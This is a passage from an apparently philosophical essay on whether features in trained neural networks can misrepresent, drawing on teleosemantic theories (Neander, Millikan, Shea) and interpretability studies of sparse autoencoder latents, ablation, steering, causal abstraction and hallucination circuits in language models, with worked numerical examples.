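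Neander argues that a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. Selection favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, so on this account the signal represents those. A frog that responds to the pellet therefore makes no error. A frog with brain damage may still make one by trying to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark enough to count.

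The frog's visual system also responds to the light that a fly reflects. Neander excludes the light from the signal's content because the system responds to the object by responding to the light, and not the other way round. This gives a reason, which the statistical theories lacked, to say that a horse feature stands for something in the scene and not for an array of pixel values. Some critics doubt that this condition is consistent with the rest of her theory.

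Shea's theory is the easiest to apply to networks. He looks for outcomes that a system produces in response to a range of inputs. Natural selection, learning or the outcomes' contribution to the system's survival must have stabilised them. What an internal state represents depends on a relation between that state and the environment, such as a correlation, that the system uses to produce those outcomes. Because learning can stabilise outcomes, a system without ancestors can still have states that misrepresent its environment.

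### What training rewards and penalises

Engineers usually train a network by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on each example. The training program calculates how the average loss would change if each weight increased slightly (the gradient), then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times.

Let *x* be the list of numbers that a feature receives from the previous layer, *w* its weights and *b* its offset. Its activation is

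a(x) = ReLU(w · x + b),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. Let ℓ be the loss on one example, and *L* the average loss over the training distribution *D*. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = E_D [ δ(x) × 1(w · x + b > 0) × x ].

Here E_D is the average over *D*, and 1(...) equals 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. The remaining factor, δ(x) = ∂ℓ/∂a, is the rate at which the loss on example x changes with the feature's activation. The network would have done better with less activation if δ is positive, and with more if δ is negative.

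In this average, an input that makes up a proportion *p(x)* of the training distribution contributes

p(x) × δ(x) × 1(w · x + b > 0) × x.

An input that never occurs in training has a *p(x)* of 0, so it contributes nothing, however the feature would have responded to it. An input that doesn't activate the feature also contributes nothing. Training can therefore directly reduce unwanted activation, but it can't directly make the feature activate on inputs it misses. If a horse doesn't activate the feature, that will change only if training on other inputs happens to change the weights in the right way.

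Suppose the training photographs include horses, with the state (3, 4, 1), and cows by day, with the state (0, 1, 6), but no cows at night. One detector uses the earlier direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), as its weights, and a second uses (−0.55, 1.7, −0.15). Both have an offset of −2, so they fire when the score *w · x* is above 2. We can call the first detector lenient because it fires on night cows, and the second strict because it doesn't.

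| Input | Lenient detector's score | Strict detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Cow by day | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cow at night | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The detectors activate identically on all the training data. If the rest of the network is the same, they also have the same loss, values of δ and gradient. Training never selected between them, so it doesn't determine whether the lenient detector misfires when it responds to a night cow. This is Fodor's case of the fox that the learner first meets after training. The same problem arises for most adversarially altered images.

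The example is simpler than a real network, because thousands of varied photographs constrain a single set of weights much more than two states do. But the earlier layers can vary too, and two whole networks can match on every training photograph and still differ on cows at night.

Suppose instead that night cows make up 1% of scenes and horses 10%, and that training continues from the lenient detector. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the network do best when the activation is 3 for a horse and 0 for anything else, and let the loss be half the squared difference from that ideal. Then δ is the activation minus its ideal value, which is 0 for the horse and 1.4 for the night cow. The gradient is

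0.01 × 1.4 × (3, 2, 5) = (0.042, 0.028, 0.070).

If each step subtracts half the gradient from the weights, the first step lowers the night cow's score from 3.4 to 3.13. It also lowers the horse's score from 5.0 to 4.85, because the two states overlap. Training on horses then partly reverses the change in the weights. If the offset stays fixed, the weights settle at about (0.57, 0.90, −0.30). The horse then scores 5.0 again, and the night cow scores 2.0, just too low for the feature to fire.

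In this case we have good reason to call the response to night cows an error, even before it disappears, because the night cows' contribution to every gradient pushed to weaken it. Real training often leaves such errors in place. If some night cows put the layer into almost the same state as some horses, no weights will separate them, and the feature may go on firing at 60% of night cows, as in the earlier example. But δ is still positive for those cows, so the feature's activations on them are misfires, however common they are. The correlational rule, by contrast, made night cows part of the feature's content once the feature fired on more than about a fifth of them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives a natural example of frequent error. Prey animals may often represent a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a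 missed predator.

Training can also include an input without penalising the response to it. In the second captioning network, the horse direction helps to caption night cows correctly, so less activation on a night cow might make the caption worse. In that case δ is negative and training supports the response. Training history can therefore distinguish two directions that have the same activation on every photograph, because δ depends on what later layers do with the activation.

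### What the optimiser adds

The training data don't distinguish the lenient detector from the strict one, but training still ends with particular weights. The gradient is a weighted sum of training states, so it can move the weights only along combinations of those states. The two detectors differ only along the direction (23, −18, 3), which is perpendicular to both training states, the horse and the cow by day, so training leaves the weights' component in that direction at its initial value.

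If that component starts at zero, the only weights that give the horse 5.0 and the day cow 0.8 are about (0.62, 0.79, 0.00). They give the night cow 3.4, so the result is almost the lenient detector. Engineers also often add a penalty for large weights, which favours the lenient detector too, because its squared weights add up to 1.0 and the strict detector's add up to 3.2.

Biases like these help us predict how a feature will respond to inputs that weren't in its training data, but they don't show that the response is correct. A component left over from random starting weights is an accident. The penalty does select, in a sense, but for small weights, and the response to night cows accompanies small weights as a heart's thumping accompanies its pumping. If we counted whatever the optimiser produces as correct, no feature could misfire on an unseen input, and we would be back to the crude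 causal theory for those inputs.

Every photograph taken after training is unseen, including ordinary photographs of horses. To say that a feature is right about those, we have to treat *D* as the population the training photographs came from, not just the photographs themselves. But a collection with no night scenes could be a sample of daytime photographs of farm animals, or a sample of all photographs of farm animals that happened to include none taken at night. In the second case, photographs of cows at night belong to the population, and their labels would count against the lenient detector. We can't determine from the collection alone which population it samples. If the engineers wrote down what they meant to sample, that might settle the question, but then their intentions would supply part of the standard.

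### Whether training counts as selection

All this assumes that gradient descent is enough like natural selection to create functions. Several philosophers accept that it is. The published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) requires that a state that represents something in the world carry information about that thing, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information. In the 2023 version, they conceded that training more clearly involves learning than selection, but replied that on some theories, including Shea's, learning is enough. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also argue that the training of language models meets the teleosemantic requirement. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude that if a feature has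 the function of representing one thing, its activation for another is an error.

One objection is that training selects whole networks, since the loss is computed from the network's final output and there is no population of rival horse features from which the best one survives. But natural selection doesn't act on hearts separately from animals either, and Neander's definition gives a part its function through its contribution to the organism's fitness. Garson has argued that selection can consist of keeping some things and losing others, even without reproduction. The case for a network is better than for an animal in one respect, because δ measures how much a feature's activation helped or harmed the output on every training example, and no one has a comparable record for the heart.

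Credit of this kind is not enough to show that training selected a direction, because the chain rule gives a δ value to any direction in a layer, even one chosen at random. That value is the dot product of the direction with the neurons' δ values. Random directions in BERT, which looked as meaningful to annotators as single neurons did, would also receive credit and blame. We would need evidence that the network carries information along a direction because doing so lowered the loss.

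Researchers could look for evidence that a direction formed because it helps on certain examples by retraining the network from the same starting weights without those examples and checking whether the direction still appears. Biologists can't rerun the evolution of the heart this way. Dalla Riva (2026) also takes an experimental approach in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, using small language models as "laboratory organisms" for a theory of how selection shapes representations.

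### Horses, words or beliefs about horses

Image classifiers are trained on photographs labelled with what they show. But pre-training, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, rewards the model only for predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a teleosemanticist who thinks such models talk about the world must show that they have functions directed at particular things in it, and that representing the world helps to fulfil those functions.

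Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, accepts that training creates functions but reaches a different conclusion about content. The paper analyses an algorithm, identified in Mallory's talk on the same work as Word2Vec, that produces word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. Using a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, Mallory concludes that the embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this account, the embedding of "horse" describes the word's contexts rather than the animal. The embeddings are also partly directive, like instructions.

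*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends this kind of conclusion to modern language models. It argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about what occurs together in text, and that fine-tuning, the further training that turns the model into a useful assistant, then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of the model's answers.

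A "horse" feature might fire on a passage in which a character in a novel mistakes a cow for a horse. This is a misfire if the feature represents horses, but it may well be correct if the feature represents facts about word use, because the character will probably go on to talk about saddles and riding. A researcher counting misfires in the same activations will therefore get different totals depending on which account they use.

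Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument that a model's states can be about real horses relies on fine-tuning. Human raters reward truthful answers, among other things, so the states that survive fine-tuning must help the model say what is true. In the 2023 version of their paper, they also reply to the objection that a model is connected to the world only through people. Most of us have never been in contact with enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned of it from others, and a language model is connected to it through people in the same way.

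The uranium example shows that information can reach a model indirectly. It doesn't show which fact about uranium, or about horses, training rewarded. Many people assume that white horses are born white, although most are born dark and turn white with age. If raters share this belief and mark the true answer down, δ will favour the features that lead to the false one. Training can be described as rewarding either true answers or answers that raters believe as long as these are the same, but it follows the raters' beliefs when they differ. The conference paper's argument therefore seems stronger when human ratings are the only source of reward. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter both the texts and the ratings as they like, so nothing in principle guarantees that a model will keep track of the world.

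The case for content about the world is better where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a Brains Blog summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models similar to language models but trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. These models develop internal states that encode the position on the board and affect which moves the models predict. If a state encodes a piece in the wrong place, the predictions will tend to be wrong, whatever people believe about the game. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention models that control robots and are rewarded in training for completing a physical task.

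A model that has been pre-trained and then fine-tuned has two histories, and either might determine what a feature is for. Penguins' flippers raise a similar problem in biology, because they evolved from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight. On "modern history" versions of the etiological theory, only recent selection determines a function, which would explain how fine-tuning could redirect a feature. But if no fine-tuning example activates a feature, its incoming weights receive no gradient from that stage. The feature would presumably keep the function pre-training gave it, so a single model could contain some features that should track patterns in text and others that should track people's beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that such contents are "alien" and match no human concept, in which case "horse" may be the wrong label on any of these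 accounts.

### The frog's fly detector

Fodor used the frog to argue that selection leaves content indeterminate. Suppose that flies were the only small, dark, moving things in the pond where the frog's ancestors lived. Catching flies then helped them exactly as much as catching small, dark, moving things. We can describe the detector's function as detecting either one, and responding to a pellet is an error only if the function is to detect flies.

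Another difficulty remains even when one property occurs without the other, because selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. In Neander's example, a change in the haemoglobin of a population of antelopes increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where better pasture improved their health. All of these effects helped the change to spread, so each could arguably count as the function of the change.

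The horse feature's training also involved a chain in which the feature responded to a certain outline, this made the caption "a horse" more likely, and the caption matched the label. On Neander's approach, the feature represents an animal with that outline. Responding to a cow at night is then not a misfire if the cow really has the outline. It might be a misfire if the cow only appears to have the outline because shadow hides its horns. On Millikan's approach, the feature represents whatever had to be there for the caption to succeed, which is a horse if the labels are accurate. More training data won't settle this disagreement, because the two approaches differ over which link in the chain determines what the feature represents.

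More varied data can reduce the indeterminacy in Fodor's version, which matters in practice, but cannot eliminate it. Engineers can add photographs of horse statues labelled "statue", so that horses and horse-shaped things no longer always coincide. If training penalises the feature for responding to the statues, its history fits "horse" better than "horse-shaped thing". Engineers could then add mules, horses in costume, and cows at night, but some properties would still always occur together in any finite dataset.

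Some teleosemanticists accept this indeterminacy. Bergman compares the frog's indeterminate content to ordinary vagueness, and thinks it is harmless because human beliefs need not share it. If a feature's content were vague in this way, some activations would be clearly correct, others would clearly be misfires, and the rest would be neither.

Martínez offers a way to reduce the remaining indeterminacy. He proposes that the frog's signal represents the natural kind that explains why the useful properties occur together, roughly the kind "fly". Horses share an outline, a gait and much else for a common reason, and there is no such reason to group horses with night cows. So the feature would represent horses, and its response to a night cow would be a misfire even if training included no night scenes. This is probably the best case for a proper domain that extends beyond the training data.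 But the training record is the same under both labels, and we can choose between them only by adding a preference for natural kinds. Artiga has extended the approach to representations of things that aren't natural kinds, which features for song titles or dates would require.

### A network without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself formed by an accidental collision of particles. Swampman talks and acts just as Davidson would. But nothing selected or designed his parts, so on the etiological theory his heart has no function, and on standard teleosemantic theories his brain states have no content. Many people find these conclusions very hard to believe.

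A random number generator could in principle produce exactly the weights of a trained image classifier. Unlike a copy of the file, which comes from the original and can share its training history, this accidental network would have no such history. It would label every photograph as the trained network does, but its horse feature would have no proper domain. If it labeled a cow photographed at night as a horse, none of its features would have misfired.

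The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to the Swampman objection. Neander suggests that our intuition about Swampman comes from a habit that is reliable in ordinary life, where anything so intricately organised for a task was designed or selected. Neander and Millikan both compare content with water. In 1700 it was natural to think that water could exist without H₂O, but this was a mistake about what water is, and content may similarly depend on history in a way that isn't obvious. Papineau argues that teleosemantics is about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman doesn't threaten it. Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce content to selection can't allow even the possibility of content without selection.

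The objection is appealing partly because we imagine Swampman as conscious. If he has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that something is red, and this already looks like content. An image classifier doesn't raise this problem so obviously, so it is easier to accept that a network formed by accident represents nothing.

Appealing to training history still has a practical problem. What the two networks will do next, including how they will respond to further training, depends on their present weights and on what engineers do with them, so knowing their origins adds nothing to the prediction. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) similarly objects that interpretability researchers want to predict failures and build models that serve us better, and that these aims have little to do with history. It instead proposes "deployment functions", where a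 system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is whatever it contributes to that.

People can give a component such a function without knowing that the component exists. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny plates and resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the plates helped it do so. A horse feature could similarly get its function from the job of captioning photographs, in both the accidental network and the trained one.

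Training explains why a feature exists, just as pumping explains why animals have hearts, and the accidental network's feature has no such explanation. For someone studying how features arise, that is the more important fact. But a person using either network would say that "a horse" is the wrong caption for a photograph of a cow, and for the same reason, because that judgement depends on what the caption is for and what is in the photograph. We can trace the error to a feature as easily in the accidental network as in the trained one.

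### The history of a latent

When the feature is a latent, it is also unclear which training history to use, the model's or the sparse autoencoder's. Beckmann and Queloz discuss at length the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It activates for references to the bridge in several languages and for images of it. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz connect this answer to the difference between applying a concept correctly and incorrectly. But the feature is a latent of a sparse autoencoder, which has its own loss and its own training.

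The autoencoder's training history and the model's can give opposite results for the same activation. Suppose the latent that reads the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) with an offset of −2 also uses this direction to rebuild the layer's state. For the night cow, the state is (3, 2, 5) and the latent's activation is 1.4. If no latent is active, the rebuilt state is (0, 0, 0) and the squared error is 9 + 4 + 25 = 38. If only this latent is active, it contributes 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.84, 1.12, 0), and the error falls to about 30.4. The autoencoder's training favours the activation as long as the penalty for using a latent is less than this reduction of about 7.6. In the first captioning network, which calls night cows horses, the model's own training penalises the layer for producing a state that extends so far along the same direction.

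If the autoencoder's training history determines the latent's function, that function is to help rebuild the layer's states, and its response to the cow at night is a success. The latent would err when its activation made the rebuilt state worse. This is a legitimate standard for an autoencoder, but it doesn't involve horses and can't support a claim that the model has made a mistake.

If the model's history counts, the latent is a measuring instrument, and the proper domain, if there is one, belongs to whatever the latent measures in the model. This choice is better for explaining the model's errors, and it lets us distinguish a misfire in the model from a bad reading by the latent. But it assumes that training selected something in the model that corresponds to the latent, and the model's training didn't determine how finely a dictionary would divide its features. Training adjusted a neuron's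 own incoming weights, so for a neuron it is at least clear which history to examine. For a latent, we would first need evidence that the model itself uses the direction as a unit.

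## Can the network's use of a feature determine it?

To find out whether a model uses a direction as a unit, we have to look at what its later layers do with it. According to consumer-based theories of content, we can also learn what the direction represents this way. A feature's consumer is whatever later part of the network takes its activation as input, and its proper domain is the set of inputs on which the consumer uses the feature successfully. Millikan's theory also depends on selection, but we can leave that out and ask only whether what the later layers do now works.

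Suppose the horse feature belongs to a network that predicts the next frame in a video of a field at night. When the feature fires, later layers predict that better light would show a mane. The feature fires on a dark shape, someone switches on a flashlight, and the next frame shows horns. The prediction was wrong, so the shape was outside the feature's proper domain and the feature misfired. We can detect the error from the next frame without first deciding what to call the feature.

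Suppose the later layers give a mane a probability of 90% and horns 10% when the feature fires, and a mane 20% and horns 80% when it doesn't. The loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to what the flashlight shows.

| What the flashlight shows | Loss if the feature fires | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A mane | 0.15 | 2.32 |
| Horns | 3.32 | 0.32 |

Let ℓ₁(x) be the loss on an input *x* with the feature held at a typical active level, and ℓ₀(x) the loss with it held at 0. The proper domain is then

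P = { x : ℓ₁(x) < ℓ₀(x) }.

A horse in fog belongs to *P* even if the feature doesn't activate, so the feature can miss as well as misfire. The training account used δ for a similar comparison, but only on inputs from the training distribution. The use-based account also covers inputs that never occurred in training. The lenient detector misfires on the first night cow it receives, and so does the same feature in a network whose weights came from a random number generator.

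The definition doesn't quite pick out horses. If the later layers predict only a mane, a lion belongs to *P* and a horse with a clipped mane doesn't. If they also predict hooves and a long face, the lion no longer belongs to *P*, and the clipped horse probably does, because most of the predictions about it are right. How closely *P* matches the set of horses depends on how much the network does with the feature.

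### Testing for use

A researcher can test whether a network uses a feature by ablating it, which means setting the feature's activation to zero while leaving the rest of the network alone. For a latent, this means subtracting its contribution from the layer's state. The latent from the earlier examples has an activation of 1.4 on the cow at night and writes along (0.6, 0.8, 0), so ablating it changes the state from (3, 2, 5) to (2.16, 0.88, 5). If a captioning network then stops producing "a horse", its later layers were using the latent for that caption. In the opposite test, amplification, the researcher raises the latent's activation on a cow by day and checks whether the caption becomes "a horse".

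Researchers can also estimate a latent's effect on a language model's output without running the model. They multiply the direction the latent writes by the matrix that converts the model's final state into logits, the scores for possible next tokens. The latent should promote the tokens with the highest scores.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked such estimates by ablation in two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 100 latents per layer whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as variants of one word. For each latent, they ran the prompt that activated it most, ablated the latent and measured the change in the logit of its top token. They then compared this with the effect of ablating a latent that fired at the same position and made a contribution of matching size, but had no coherent group of tokens. The coherent latent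 had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect was 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

This is good evidence that the model uses these latents to choose tokens. But only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma-2 models passed the test for a coherent group. Others may affect later computation without promoting any recognisable word, for example by changing which earlier positions in the text the model draws information from. We would learn little about how the model uses those latents from a list of promoted tokens.

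### What a latent detects and what it promotes

Most automated labelling still has a language model describe what the texts that most activate a feature have in common. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared this method with two based on outputs. One gives the describing model the tokens that the feature should promote according to its weights. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the describing model the tokens whose logits change most.

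The researchers tested descriptions of about 12,000 features, both latents and neurons, from four language models. In the input test, another model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, then did the same for each of two random features. A judge model had to pick the text that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

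Descriptions based on activations generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins. Combining the two kinds usually worked best on both tests. In one example, a feature activates mainly on sentences about business competition, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for trade wars and bidding wars. A sentence about two supermarkets cutting prices fits the activation-based description, but on a consumer-based account it belongs to the proper domain only if promoting "war" improves the prediction.

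Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents. The descriptions were similar for 41% and complemented each other for 23%. For another 23%, the output-based description was a more general version of the other, and the remaining 13% had no clear relation between the two. They considered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among latents in general.

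They also examined "dead" latents, which no text in a large collection activates. Using output-based descriptions and tokens, they constructed prompts that activated 62% of the dead latents they tried in one part of Gemma-2 2B and 9% in another. A latent whose actual domain appeared empty in the collection could still have a use that researchers could read from its weights. They used many prompts, mostly a single token after the marker that opens a text, so we can't infer from these successes what would ordinarily activate the latents.

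Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a sharper division. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B and, for each latent, listed the 20 tokens it appears to promote, judging by its weights. A latent's input score is the proportion of its most activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of the best-ranked token on the list, after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. Few latents scored high on both.

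One early latent, which activates on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" instead of writing "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

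These results are compatible with a consumer-based account, which doesn't expect what a feature detects to match what it is used for. The horse feature leads the network to predict a mane, but its content isn't "mane". Predicting "school" generally works when the word "primary" has just appeared, so the early latent's use supports the same label as its activations. The late latent resembles an instruction more than a report. Its use succeeds when "hair" is the right next word, whatever words came before, so its proper domain consists of the contexts where "hair" comes next.

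In practice, a feature's activations are a poor guide to its effects. Some evidence comes from steering, which means changing activations to direct a model's output. Arad and colleagues report that removing latents with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold over previously published scores on a standard benchmark. Compared with their own run without the filter, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing latents only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour isn't the best way to change that behaviour.

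### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed criteria for when a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. They apply relative to a task:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could misrepresent the property.

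Harding turns these into tests with probing classifiers, small networks that researchers train to read a property from another network's activations. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. Its brain may carry easily readable details of the walls' texture, even if those details play no part in finding the food. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on it and see whether performance changes.

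The second criterion separates the two captioning networks from earlier, whose directions carry the same information but have different uses.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes our descriptions of a model less general. This matters if we want to know what a direction represents across all tasks. But it seems hard to decide whether the direction has misfired without referring to a task. Suppose the same horse feature also helps to trigger an alarm when a large animal walks onto a road. If the feature responds to a cow at night, that response is an error for the caption but a success for the alarm. The paper also argues for dropping the third criterion, because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures. Even if we drop it as a condition for being a representation, we still need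 to know what would count as an error.

### Almost implementing a simpler model

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated system. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule that computes each variable's value from the values of others. Intervening on the model means overriding a rule, for example by fixing a variable at 1. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the theory to say what it takes for a neural network to implement an algorithm.

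Let *L* be the network and *H* the simpler model. We need a translation τ from states of the network to values of the variables in *H*, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on *H*. The translations must satisfy

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention *i*. In other words, we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the simpler model, and the answer must be the same.

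Suppose later layers compute 2*a* − 1 from the latent's activation, *a* = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 2). They predict a mane if the result is positive and horns otherwise. The simpler model has three variables: the kind of animal, whether a horse is present, and the prediction. It sets "horse present" to 1 for a horse and 0 for a cow, and predicts a mane if the value is 1. We translate activations above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0.

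| Run | Activation | Network's prediction | Simpler model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3.0 | Mane | Mane |
| Cow by day | 0 | Horns | Horns |
| Horse, with activation set to 0 | 0 | Horns | Horns |
| Cow by day, with activation set to 3.0 | 3.0 | Mane | Mane |
| Cow at night | 1.4 | Mane | Horns |

The simpler model passes every test on horses and on cows by day, including those in which we copy the activation from one animal to the other, and fails only on cows at night. If we keep this model as our account of what the network computes, we can say that the network's error on a cow at night is to produce a latent activation that translates as "horse present". The later layers then respond as they would to a horse.

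But we could replace "horse present" with "horse or night cow present", and the new model would agree with the network on every row. Geiger and colleagues face the same choice with a network that judges whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether those two answers agree. Strictly speaking, if the network treats one mismatched pair as a match, it implements a more complicated model in which that pair is an exception, though it is natural to say that it misrepresents the pair. They conclude that misrepresentation by such intermediate states seems to depend on preferring some less accurate abstractions to more accurate ones.

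They suggest two reasons for such a preference. A larger system may treat the wrong output as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler model may predict behaviour better in general. Simplicity won't help much with our latent, because the disjunctive model, like the disjunctive label, better predicts its response to night cows. The simpler model better predicts how the network will change under correction, but only if something treats a mane as the wrong prediction.

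Causal abstraction also needs limits on the translation. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, if any translation is allowed, a network that performs a task and meets a few mild conditions implements every algorithm for that task. Many researchers therefore allow only linear translations, such as rotating a layer's activation space. In earlier work, Geiger and others found the shape-and-face algorithm in a trained network only after such a rotation, so its variables corresponded to directions rather than neurons. Geiger and colleagues don't think one restriction will suit every purpose. They recommend looking for the algorithm that best predicts what a system will do on new inputs and after further learning.

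### Known names and invented answers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found what looks like a natural misfire in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network, with 30 million features, to stand in for the model's neurons. For a given prompt, they traced which of these features raised or lowered the activations of others, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activations in the original model.

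When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him. The tracing suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and they also seem to be active by default when a name appears. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

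The interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question didn't produce a refusal, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activations. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism.

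They then asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It named a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's own authors, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active on the Karpathy question, though weakly compared with the Jordan question, and none were active on the Batson question. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to suppress the default reply, even though the model couldn't name one of his papers.

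These features misfired if they represent the model's ability to answer the question, but not if they represent familiar names, because Karpathy's name is familiar to the model. A researcher who looked only at which names activate them might well label them "familiar name". But their effect on the "can't answer" group supports the view that they represent the ability to answer, since suppressing the default reply works well only when the model has an answer to give. On a consumer-based account, their response to Karpathy's name is then an error, which can't be seen from a list of activating inputs.

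One could reply that the features were accurate and the error was in how the later layers used them. An engineer could fix the problem by making the features respond to questions that the model can answer, or by making the later layers require more than a familiar name. The consumer-based account places the error in the features because it takes the consumer's treatment of them as given. That is less convincing when a feature has several consumers. If other layers successfully use the same features to recall what Karpathy works on, then "familiar name" explains most of the consumers' successes, and the fault lies in the one consumer that treats familiarity as knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues traced the features' effect on the refusal, so their experiments don't show which description is correct.

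### What counts as success

Later layers process an activation of 1.4 the same way whether a distant horse or a cow at night produced it. Other activations may distinguish the two cases, but if those are also the same, so is everything that follows. A complete record of how later layers use a feature is therefore not enough to separate its correct activations from its misfires, because we also have to know which results are successes.

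*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes a related distinction. A system may respond to a state's position in some internal space even if its operations aren't sensitive to what the state is about. Ablation shows that later layers depend on the activation, but not that they depend on whether a horse is present.

An obvious standard for a language model is next-token loss, which was used in pre-training. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online essay, argues that a language model that predicts the next tokens well is not misrepresenting anything by its own standard. Inventing an answer may then count as a success. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without the formatting that marks a conversation with the assistant, it added "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues call this reasonable,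 because such a sentence in the training data probably goes on to name a sport.

Suppose the text does name a sport, and a model that spreads its probability across sports gives the right one 10%. Its loss on that word is 3.3 bits. If the model instead puts 90% of its probability on an apology and cuts the probability of each sport to a tenth, the right sport gets 1% and the loss is 6.6 bits. An activation that suppresses the apology therefore lowers the loss in this case, even though the model has no information about Batkin.

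Task reward can give the opposite result. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and declining earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns more on average than declining when

p > c / (1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. A guess about Batkin with a 10% chance of being right then has an average reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. So whoever sets the penalty also sets the proper domain of a feature that makes the model answer. Changing the penalty can turn the same activation from a success into a misfire without changing the network, whereas raising the horse feature's firing threshold changed only its actual domain.

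Truth is a third standard, and it can differ from the other two. Suppose the features fire on the Batkin question and the model answers "Pickleball". The table shows whether the features succeeded, depending on what Batkin plays.

| Standard | He plays tennis | He plays pickleball |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss, compared with apologising | Success | Success |
| Average reward, if wrong answers cost 1 | Misfire | Misfire |
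| Truth of the answer | Misfire | Success |

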